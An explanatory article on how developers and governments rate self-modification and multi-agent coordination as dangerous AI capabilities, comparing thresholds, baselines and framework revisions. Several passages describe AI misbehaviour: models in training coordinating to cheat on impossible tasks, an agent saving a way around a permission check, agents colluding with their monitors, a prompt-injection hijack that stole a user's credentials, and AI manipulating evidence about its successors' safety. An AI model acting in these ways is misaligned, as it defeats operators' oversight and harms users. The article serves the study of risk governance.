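# Self-modification and multi-agent coordination as high-risk capabilities in dual-use assessments of AI

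## Dual use, self-modification and multi-agent coordination explained

A dual-use assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured judgement of how much severe harm could come from abilities that also do good. Assessors usually group related abilities into capability classes, such as help with biological or chemical weapons and offensive hacking, and rate each class. Two further classes concern agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on their surroundings. In self-modification, an agent changes its own memory, software or learned parameters, or the model that will run its later copies. In multi-agent coordination, several agents share information or divide work, so each agent's actions depend on those of the others.

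The usual reason for ranking self-modification and multi-agent coordination beside or above help with weapons is that both act on a system's other abilities, though neither injures anyone directly. If a system can change itself after an assessment, the test results describe a version that may no longer be running. If it can combine with other systems, tests of a single agent may miss what the group can do. Knowledge of virology may be gravely dangerous, but it does not make test results outdated or incomplete in these ways. The strength of this reasoning depends partly on definitions, because both terms cover everything from routine engineering to systems that nobody has built.

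### The meaning of dual use

In export control, "dual use" describes goods with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples. The sense that shaped AI policy comes from the life sciences. In October 2003 a committee of the US National Academies released *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which described a "dual use" dilemma in which the same techniques can serve human welfare or bioterrorism. The committee wanted reviewers to examine seven classes of experiment before anyone carried them out: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, confer resistance to useful drugs, make a pathogen more virulent, make it spread more easily, widen the range of hosts it infects, help it escape detection, or turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. Under its proposal,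 local biosafety committees would weigh benefit against danger and send the harder cases to a national body.

The 2004 charter of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, similarly defines dual use as research "with legitimate scientific purpose that may be misused" to threaten public health or national security. Both definitions apply the label to research and assume that a person would misuse it.

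President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) moved the "dual-use" label from research to models. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third need not involve a malicious person.

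In June 2024, policy researchers who wanted developers to report dangerous abilities to the US government drew up a longer list for their proposed disclosure scheme. It had four headings:

- research on, development of and acquisition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- advanced offensive cyber abilities
- social engineering, including deception, persuasion, manipulation and political strategy
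- model autonomy, including long-term planning, situational awareness, and autonomous replication and adaptation

Many of the experts the researchers interviewed complained independently that existing definitions were too vague. The researchers also wanted developers to consider sharing evidence of a model's propensity to cause extreme harm, which is different from its ability to do so.

Self-modification appears on that list only as "adaptation", in the last item of the last heading. Other documents from the same year gave it more prominence. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which scientists agreed on at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in March, listed autonomous replication or improvement alongside weapons development and cyberattacks. In October the Biden administration, in its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United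 States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), told government testers to examine whether models could help with cyber operations and with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could automate the development of other models with such abilities. Some developers set a capability threshold for automated AI research, meaning a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. None of the three government and expert lists has an entry for coordination between agents.

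The 2023 definition is no longer in force, since President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. In his own order of June 2026, he asked agencies to identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber abilities. That is a much narrower idea of what makes an AI model dual-use, and on its face it leaves out both self-modification and multi-agent coordination.

### Misuse and a system's own conduct

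The order's third example points to the distinction between malicious use and malfunctions, which recurs throughout the subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, treats the two separately and includes loss of control under malfunctions. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

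*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two forms of misuse. Malicious actors may deploy their own agents, at present chiefly for cyber operations, or hijack other people's agents. In one hijacking, attackers hid instructions in a website, and Google's Antigravity agent read them and stole a user's credentials and code.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno points out that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both. For example, a model may help a criminal by obeying instructions, or break rules only because it is trying to be useful. A system is both dangerous and misaligned when it carries out much of a harmful operation in pursuit of a goal that its operators did not intend.

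Self-modification and coordination matter both when people misuse AI and when AI misbehaves on its own. A criminal might write malware that rewrites itself to escape detection, or an agent might, unprompted, save a trick for getting around its permissions and use it again. A criminal might also direct fifty agents against one company, or agents working for an honest company might help one another cheat. The remedies differ, because screening customers and watching accounts may stop the criminal but do little about an agent that misbehaves inside its developer's own network.

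The division also affects how an assessor can measure the danger. CSIS considers an ability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". To apply that test, an assessor specifies an outcome and an actor, then asks what the model adds to the actor's existing means. With weapons, this is hard but well defined, because an assessor can compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. With self-modification, the actor may be the system itself, which has no earlier, AI-free version to serve as a baseline.

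### Self-modification as a ladder

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model. Many researchers call the scaffold a harness. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists its parts as tools, context (the information assembled for each call to the model), memory, stored skills and executable code. The agent can in principle change any of these parts, as well as the model.

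Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put this in symbols. They write an agent system as Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ}), where the ψᵢ are the underlying models, the Cᵢ their prompts and memories, the Wᵢ their tools, and Γ the architecture that connects them. A self-evolving strategy f takes the present system, the record τ of what it has just done and the feedback r that it received, and returns a changed system:

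f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

To count as self-modification, a change must come from the agent's own experience and persist. An agent that rereads and corrects a draft has not modified itself, because nothing carries over to the next task.

Such changes can be ordered by what the agent alters. At the lowest level, it edits its notes. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes Dynamic Cheatsheet, a 2025 system that keeps a memory of useful strategies and snippets. The system answers each query using the memory built from earlier ones, then updates the memory without changing the underlying model.

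At the next level, the agent rewrites its scaffold, the orchestration code that governs how it carries out its work. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a Self-Improving Coding Agent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) regard this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because both people and the agent can inspect and edit a scaffold.

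Some systems also let a model change its own weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. In a system called SEAL, the model writes its own training data and training settings, and a fixed fine-tuning procedure uses them to update the weights. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) gives the model more direct control with SELFWRITE, in which the model writes a program that is itself the edit to the weights.

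On the top rung, the system builds its successor. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the AI company Anthropic, describes this as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company added, "We are not there yet". AI systems do, however, already do parts of the work.

Writers who rate the risk of different levels of self-modification tend to rate each level as riskier than the last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates choosing a stored skill as low risk, an agent editing its own system prompt as high and fine-tuning as very high. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) gives slightly lower ratings, with moderate to high risk for changes to prompts and planning and high risk for changes to weights. These ratings are judgements, and the second paper is a design proposal that reports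 no experiment.

Danger may not increase steadily with each rung of the ladder. Gong and colleagues separate three properties that need not increase together: how long a change lasts, how much of the system it can reach, and how far the system runs the process without outside intervention. They imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One produces an unsafe answer and keeps nothing. The other stores the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and applies it in later jobs, and a model trained on those jobs may also learn it. The second agent's change begins near the bottom of the ladder, but it could well be more dangerous than a change to the weights that people have tested and approved.

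"Recursive" self-improvement needs similar care, because some definitions are stricter than others. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* applies the term to a system that modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated version to do further tasks and make further changes. Gong and colleagues reserve "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. In the notation above, f has to change as well as Π. Anthropic's definition is stricter still, since it requires a whole successor. An agent that improves its own code several times meets the first definition, may or may not meet the second, and falls well short of the third. To interpret a high rating for "recursive self-improvement", readers need to know which definition the assessor used.

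Self-replication is a different ability from self-modification. An agent that copies its weights to another computer changes where it runs and how many copies exist, but the new copy can do only what the original could, so earlier tests still describe it. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether models will choose dangerous actions, accordingly puts self-duplication under "self-proliferation". The IDAIS statement covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability under a single red line but distinguishes between them. Self-replication and self-modification can also be combined, which is what "replication and adaptation" meant in the 2024 disclosure list.

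Routine updates by developers also change a model's weights, often drastically. Gao and colleagues distinguish self-modification from these updates by the "locus of autonomy", because in ordinary development human engineers curate the data and schedule the updates. This distinction has become less clear now that AI agents write much of the code behind a new model. Chen and colleagues instead describe three levels of human review. At the first, a person reviews every change. At the second, an automatic signal is used to evaluate the changes, while people audit the results and decide on deployment. At the third, the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review. The closer a process is to the third level, the less sense it makes to call it a routine update.

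### Coordination between agents

Coordination has no comparable ladder, and the word covers very different situations. Three distinctions help to sort them.

Coordination among AI agents may be assigned by people or arise spontaneously, without being designed. In June 2026 Anthropic described assigned coordination, in which its engineers intentionally set up agents to delegate hours of work to other agents. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, spontaneous coordination occurred when OpenAI models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat.

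Coordination may also be permitted or unsanctioned, depending on whether the operator consents to it. Assigned coordination is often permitted and spontaneous coordination is often unsanctioned, but there are exceptions. Agents with a shared message board may spontaneously work out a division of labour that their operator is glad to permit. If an attacker hijacks agents at several companies and sets them to work together, the coordination is assigned but unsanctioned, because none of the agents' proper operators has allowed it.

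Finally, coordination may be harmless or collusive. It is collusive when it works against the people the agents are supposed to serve, or against outsiders whom the rules protect. For example, two sellers' pricing agents collude against customers if they settle on a high price, and an agent assigned to check another's work colludes against their operator if it lets faults pass. Coordination without permission is not necessarily collusive, since agents may swap harmless notes through a channel that nobody approved. Permitted coordination can also be unsafe, as when a gang's agents cooperate exactly as the gang instructs, which is simply misuse.

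A practical test for coordination among AI agents is whether a change in one agent's messages or actions would alter what another does. If a thousand copies of a model each answer a different customer and receive nothing from one another, they add scale without coordinating. They may still fail in the same way at the same time because they share the same weights. This can look planned from outside, so taxonomies of multi-agent risk have to distinguish shared failures from influence between agents.

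The two capability classes also overlap. In Gao and colleagues' notation, Π can stand for a whole team and Γ for how its members work together, so a team that reorganises itself has modified itself. An agent that writes to shared memory changes the other agents' later behaviour as well as its own.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The evidence on severe AI risks is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers work published before December 2025, notes robust empirical evidence of cyberattacks and of harms from AI-generated media. The case for risks from future abilities relies instead on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A later review, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), still found that the evidence for catastrophic risks came mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments.

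Policy documents, such as developers' frameworks and executive orders, show what an institution has decided to guard against and promised to do. They are poor evidence that the danger is real, because an institution may act out of caution or under political pressure. Surveys show what experts believe, but agreement among experts is much more informative when they have observed different things than when they have all read the same few papers.

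Theory can establish that an outcome is possible, or that it follows from stated assumptions. For instance, a proof might establish that a self-improving system could abandon its original goals, but not that any real system meets the proof's assumptions. Experiments do more, because changing one condition while holding the others fixed can show what caused a difference. However, the result holds for the models, prompts and tools tested, and may not carry over to a newer model or to agents with real permissions and months to use them.

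An incident shows that a failure can happen outside an experiment, but one case is not enough to estimate how often, because nobody knows how many similar deployments ran without trouble or how many failures went unnoticed. The company whose system was involved usually provides the account, and investigators have to reconstruct the causes from whatever logs survive.

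## How developers and governments decide which capabilities are most dangerous

Many ratings of dangerous AI capabilities come from the companies that build the models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, compares the published severe-risk policies of twelve developers, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to Naver and NVIDIA. Governments have used company frameworks as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance.

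### From threat model to safeguard

Assessors start with a harm and work back to the abilities that could cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff write a threat model for each ability they suspect, tracing step by step how it could lead to harm on that scale. Abilities that meet a set of criteria become Tracked Categories, which are currently biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

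OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds for each class. A model reaches the High threshold when it would significantly increase the risk from a known route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold when it would open a route to such harm that has no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

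In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Nobody can safely test that directly, so OpenAI tests related skills and sets an "indicative threshold" for each test, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High. On one test, which asks models to find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, the threshold is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among twelve experts with doctorates. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 48.44%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For some newer tests of Critical biological capability, OpenAI had difficulty deciding what score should count, and set provisional thresholds using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

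Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best scaffolds available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores, asks for further studies if it wants them, and uses the scores to help judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group then considers whether the safeguards would hold against a malicious user and against a misaligned model, and company leaders make the final decision.

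Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows much the same order, with "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. Tests for weapons capabilities have to be conservative because outsiders may try much harder than Google's testers to get weapons help out of a model. For AI research, Google may also use its own rate of progress as evidence, because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into that research than it does.

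This procedure suits a model that stays the same between assessments. OpenAI reassesses a system when it plans a new deployment, significantly changes the conditions of an existing one, or finds that an update has brought an unexpectedly large gain in ability. Google DeepMind checks for material changes after a round of post-training. Developers control most of these events, but an agent can store a workaround, as in Gong and colleagues' example, without a new release that would prompt a test.

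### Added risk and its baseline

The CSIS test measures what a model adds to an actor's existing means, which assessors call marginal risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stresses this comparison in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A model adds little if a criminal could get the same help from a textbook and a search engine, but it may add a great deal if it does the difficult part of the work, or does it for people who would otherwise have failed.

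How dangerous a model looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI measures help with known biological threats against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares its misuse levels with a world without generative AI. For help with novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes the same model look less dangerous because it already includes some of the help that AI gives.

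Developers also use "marginal risk" in a different sense, to compare their models with those of competitors. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It would also have to judge that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

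Whether a model counts as dangerous can depend on the baseline. A model that helps novices make weapons remains dangerous against a fixed baseline, however many other models do the same. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each careless release makes the next one easier to justify because the next one appears to add less risk. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve the risk report if this kind of comparison with competitors' models, called marginal analysis, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

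Neither version works well for self-improvement, where the possible harm comes from how quickly a whole research organisation moves. Developers therefore compare the current pace of AI research with its pace in an earlier period, which they have to choose.

### Five criteria, applied to both classes

A risk has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria for the ability behind it to become a Tracked Category:

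- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the threat model reaches the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: people could not bring about the same outcome with the tools of, for example, 2021, at the same scale or cost, or in the hands of the same kind of actor.
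- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

OpenAI has judged that self-improvement meets the criteria for high-risk capabilities. Its concern is that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that new abilities appear faster than the company can find and contain their risks, and people may lose control of the system. This is plausible, but the severity comes from the abilities that self-improvement produces, such as the ability to attack power grids.

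Researchers can at least partly measure self-improvement by giving a model real research tasks and counting how many it completes. Those tasks are only proxies for running a research programme. OpenAI says that one test with a small language model does not show that an AI system could design and run training at the largest scale. A company can also measure the time between one generation of models and the next, but this reveals acceleration only after it has begun.

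People were improving AI long before 2021, but the possibility of a very fast process that depends little on human researchers is new. The harm would not be instantaneous, because OpenAI looks for an acceleration that lasts several months. The risk therefore meets the last criterion only if the harm is irremediable. OpenAI calls it "potentially irremediable", and a company that could notice the acceleration in time and stop it would have a remedy.

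Coordination between agents is harder to fit into the criteria for dangerous capabilities, although it is easy to see how it could plausibly cause harm. If an agent that checks another's code colludes with it, the other could plant a weakness that escapes review. OpenAI gives a similar example, listing "colluding with oversight models" as one way a model might undermine safeguards.

The main obstacle to assessing coordination is measuring it. Self-improvement tests score one model's result on a task, but coordination is a property of a group and depends on which models take part, how many copies there are, what messages they can send and what goal each has. Ten different models form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even before a tester varies anything else. Assessors who find no collusion in one arrangement learn little about the others, and some of the agents a model later encounters will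 belong to other companies.

A high score from a group of agents may not be evidence of coordination. In one of its cyber evaluations, OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents, which are further agents that each work on part of the job. This was a sensible way to find out what Astra could do, but a success might come from dividing the work or simply from using more computing. To separate the two, testers would have to give the same total computing to agents that cannot communicate. Tests like this also count permitted coordination towards the cyber rating, so it raises that score but is not reported as a separate risk.

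Results on the other criteria are mixed. Coordination could meet the severity test if the group of agents had strong cyber or biological abilities, but much less easily without them. The harm may not be net new, because human gangs already divide work and criminals controlled networks of infected computers well before 2021. However, the criterion allows for a change in cost or actor, so a lone criminal who could direct the equivalent of a skilled team might count as net new. Whether the harm is irremediable depends largely on detection. An operator can switch off agents that it catches colluding, but successful collusion between an agent and its monitor would stop the operator from noticing.

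OpenAI has a second tier, called Research Categories, for abilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and for abilities that do no direct harm but could weaken existing safeguards. Collusion is one example in this tier, listed under undermining safeguards. If testers find such behaviour in a model rated High or Critical in a tracked category, the case for that model's safeguards has to hold up despite it.

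OpenAI does not necessarily consider abilities in the second tier less dangerous. That tier also includes nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully without classified information. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the scheme, describes the tracked classes as those with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". Coordination could therefore stay out of the top tier for years because tests for it are immature, even if the danger grew.

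### Thresholds for automated AI research

The three developers word their self-improvement thresholds differently, and each compares present progress with a different past.

| Developer and level | Wording | Compared with | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | The same researchers in 2024 | Security controls that meet the High standard |
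| OpenAI, Critical | "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", shown by "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time, "sustainably for several months" | Equivalent progress in 2024 | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models "able to fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that likely relates to automation | Both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without significant AI contributions | Outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and has significant redactions |
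| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Historical rates | Recommended security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | "Can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" | The cost of the human team | Recommended security level 4 |

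All of these thresholds are at or near the top of the self-modification ladder, where AI systems build their successors. None covers an agent that edits its own memory or scaffold, unless the edits speed up AI research. Under a separate category, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, Anthropic considers one covert form of self-modification, in which AI systems working inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

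Anthropic's term "dramatic acceleration" has needed the most explanation. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that each researcher becomes twice as productive. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that version 3.1 meant only the faster advance in capabilities. The two can differ greatly. If researchers write code twice as fast but still wait just as long for experiments to finish, the field may advance only a little faster.

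Anthropic illustrates doubling with numbers in a footnote. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, "effective" computing grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate of progress would bring two normal years' growth, multiplying effective computing by 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's fivefold speed would multiply it by 9⁵, or about 59,000, if it lasted a full year. OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical is therefore far more demanding than Anthropic's doubling, although OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent" could trigger the same level earlier.

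Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, added further conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or more computing, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

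Under these conditions, Anthropic does not count AI tools as crossing the threshold if they keep progress steady by making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as a shortage of chips. This holds even if progress would have been dramatically slower without the tools, since the trend may continue at the same pace. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway improvement. However, a model's contribution to research could become very large without triggering this part of the threshold, and a competitor or thief with more chips might get a real acceleration from the same model. The separate test of whether models can replace the whole research staff would detect only the extreme case.

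Google's wording leaves even more to judgement, because the company does not say how much acceleration is "substantial". It says acceleration will probably come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", and treats this as a reason against the costliest security at this level, since someone who steals only the weights does not get the whole system. This is one of the few places where a self-improvement threshold touches on coordination.

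### Collusion as a category of its own

Shanghai AI Laboratory recognises coordination more formally, listing collusion as one of seven risk areas in its technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The others are uncontrolled autonomous AI research, self-replication, strategic deception, persuasion, cyber offence, and biological and chemical risks. The laboratory sorts models into zones. Developers can routinely deploy a green-zone model if they keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model calls for stronger mitigations and controlled deployment, and a red-zone model calls for suspending development, deployment or both.

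Like OpenAI's thresholds, the zones tie each rating to a response. But the scorecard has a separate line for collusion, so assessors have to look for it even if a model's cyber and biological scores are low. Assessors still face the same measurement problem, because they must decide which agents to put together, what the agents can say to one another and how much collusion is too much.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act, singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It treats self-improvement as one possible route to loss of control, and separately lists collusion with other AI systems among the model tendencies that may be sources of risk. Developers who follow the Code therefore have reason to consider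 both, although neither is a main heading. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) uses the same four headings and explains how the company's practices match the Code and Californian law.

### Whether self-improvement is rated most dangerous

Google's framework best supports the claim that developers rate self-improvement as the most dangerous class. Its security levels follow a scale for protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND, with higher levels defending against more capable attackers. Google DeepMind recommends only level "2+" for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research and level 4 for one that can automate it. It reasons that someone with such a model and enough computers could soon reach abilities far beyond those in the other classes.

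The level 4 recommendation is weaker than it sounds, because Google emphasises that the whole industry must adopt that level and may accept lower security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. The ranking shows which weights Google would least like an attacker to steal, which is not quite the same as which ability is most likely to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI's framework, by contrast, treats self-improvement more lightly than biology or cyber at the High level. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only strong security controls. One that reaches High in biology also needs safeguards against misuse before release. One that reaches High in cyber needs both, plus safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. The lighter treatment of self-improvement makes sense because OpenAI regards High in this class as an early milestone,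 a time to prepare for the Critical level. In any of the three classes, a model that reaches Critical requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Cyber was also the first class in which OpenAI placed a model at Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was then in development. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

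The main evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours, on a build that turned out to lack some security features. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. A perfect score on a public benchmark was weaker evidence, because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, it recalled a different, known vulnerability and used that instead.

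In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evidence therefore conflicted, and OpenAI chose the more cautious rating. On self-improvement, Astra still scored below the indicative threshold for High, let alone Critical, on a test of debugging research experiments.

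"Most dangerous" can therefore mean two things. It can mean the class of capability that could do the most harm if models became good enough at it, and Google makes a serious case that this is automated research. It can also mean the class that has come closest to severe harm so far, which is cyber offence according to OpenAI's published ratings. None of the three companies' frameworks sets a formal level for coordination, so it can't be ranked against automated research or cyber offence on the basis of those frameworks.

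### Thresholds that change as models approach them

A threshold is useful as a promise only if the company does not move it when the promise becomes hard to keep. Critics have doubted from the start that companies will hold to their thresholds, and those for AI research are especially easy to reinterpret because they depend on words such as "substantially" and "dramatic". The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written after the 2025 revision, praises the clearer structure but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

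Anthropic's policy has the longest public record of revision, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The original version had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. The October 2024 version turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because Anthropic said these abilities did not need stronger safeguards at the level it had first considered. That version also introduced a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold into two levels, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and one for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress.

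On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for entry-level research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy with one that has no separate threshold for entry-level research, although it notes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

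The timing looks bad, but it does not show that Anthropic dropped the threshold to avoid its requirements. Crossing the old threshold would have required the company to make the case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Under the new policy, it must publish a risk report that covers misalignment every three to six months. This broadens the reporting obligation but weakens the link between a particular research ability and a particular response.

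The larger change was to Anthropic's commitment to pause. According to GovAI's analysis, Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to do the latter alone. It describes a collective action problem in which a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, so the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid.

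This argument has force, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". But the argument would apply equally well to almost any unilateral commitment, so the change matters beyond one company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published on the day of the rewrite, predicted that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

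Some revision is unavoidable. OpenAI retired one self-improvement test because models were close to the maximum score, and another partly because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. Replacing a test does not change the threshold, whereas both of Anthropic's later clarifications of "dramatic acceleration" changed what the threshold means by ruling out readings under which a model would have crossed it sooner. Anthropic described the April change as mostly a matter of clarity. In July it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

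OpenAI is now making a similar revision. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, citing Astra and an incident in which its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Much of the framework dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

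Meanwhile, OpenAI already had a Critical model when it improvised the Critical safeguards that the 2025 text had left unspecified. It stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The company slowed down at considerable cost. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating.

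The promised replacement does not appear to have been published by early December 2026, and the August announcement does not mention coordination. OpenAI's practice has moved a little toward addressing it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes using teams of the company's strongest models to attack its own research systems. Among other things, the teams try to "communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from". This tests whether the isolation holds, but it does not measure how well the agents would work together if it failed, which a threshold for coordination would require.

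Google has also revised its framework, issuing four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. The latest adds a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant risks that may appear before the severe ones. One of these levels covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. An agent with those abilities would presumably be better at hiding collusion, but the level applies to a single model rather than a group.

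### Proposed rules for automated research

Anthropic's recommendations to the industry contain the most detailed proposal for what should happen once AI can automate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer then be able to argue strongly that neither users backed by a powerful state nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe with the model or its stolen weights. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, for example because nobody has trained dangerous goals into them.

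That last argument is unusually difficult to make because, by then, AI systems may be doing much of the research the safety case depends on and may be capable of manipulating it. Anthropic therefore wants developers to examine whether their key evidence is suspect. Weapons assessments rarely have this problem, because the thing being assessed, such as a pathogen, does not help produce the analysis.

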